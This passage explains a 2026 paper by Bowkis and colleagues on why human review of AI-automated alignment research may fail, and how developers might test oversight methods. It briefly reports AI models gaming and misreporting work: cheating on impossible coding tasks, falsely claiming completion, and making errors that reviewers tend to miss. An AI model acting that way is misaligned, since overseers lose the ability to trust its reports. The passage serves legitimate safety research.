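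Critiques improve the work as long as the model keeps finding faults and the developer keeps fixing them. But once the model reports no more faults, the developer has to decide whether to believe it, as one participant pointed out in the discussion of Wentworth's post.

### Research in which human judgment is systematically wrong

That question matters most when the work is safety research, which Leike hoped AI systems could do under human supervision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could fail even if the AI systems have no hidden aims.

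Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. In others, human judgment is systematically flawed, meaning people tend to err in the same direction. They put much of scientific research in this second group and give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments and Einstein's theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea.

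Research on whether an AI system is safe has fewer opportunities for that kind of correction. A developer cannot release a powerful system just to see whether it does serious harm. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the system's behaviour in tests, and judge how well that evidence predicts behaviour after release. If the judgment is too optimistic, the developer may not discover the mistake until after release. Leike's case rests partly on being able to make small improvements and measure the results, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will catch the errors that matter most.

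They also expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. An AI system may also make errors that no person would, such as testing its successor's honesty with a file whose name reveals the purpose of the test. It may produce more work than anyone can review carefully, and eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. At present, they say, many errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite tests on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

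Reviewers could judge every paper correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the papers as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that safe and unsafe are equally likely, and each result is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the ten results are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. If all ten are in effect the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is 33%. Treating such results as independent is the same mistake as counting a hundred raters with a shared bias as a hundred separate opinions.

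Leike answers part of this by pointing out that if people cannot evaluate safety research, then research by humans is in trouble too, because nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else that it worked. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains such errors, but they argue that AI research will contain more that go undetected. They did not compare the two by experiment.

They may be too generous in classifying writing as a fuzzy task for which people can give a reliable training signal. Trained writers and ordinary readers disagreed about AI passages, so the signal depends a good deal on whom a developer asks.

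Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. A developer could train AI systems on tasks that people can judge and hope the ability carries over to tasks they cannot, but confirming this would require judging the harder tasks. Or the developer could divide a hard judgment into easier ones, as critiques and debate try to do. Some of the smaller questions would still call for judgment, such as how relevant one experiment is to a system's future behaviour, so dividing the work helps only if people answer the smaller questions more accurately than the original one. To test this, Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts different kinds of help with tasks that an expert can judge easily, then using the expert's verdicts to see which kind works. They also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI assistance.
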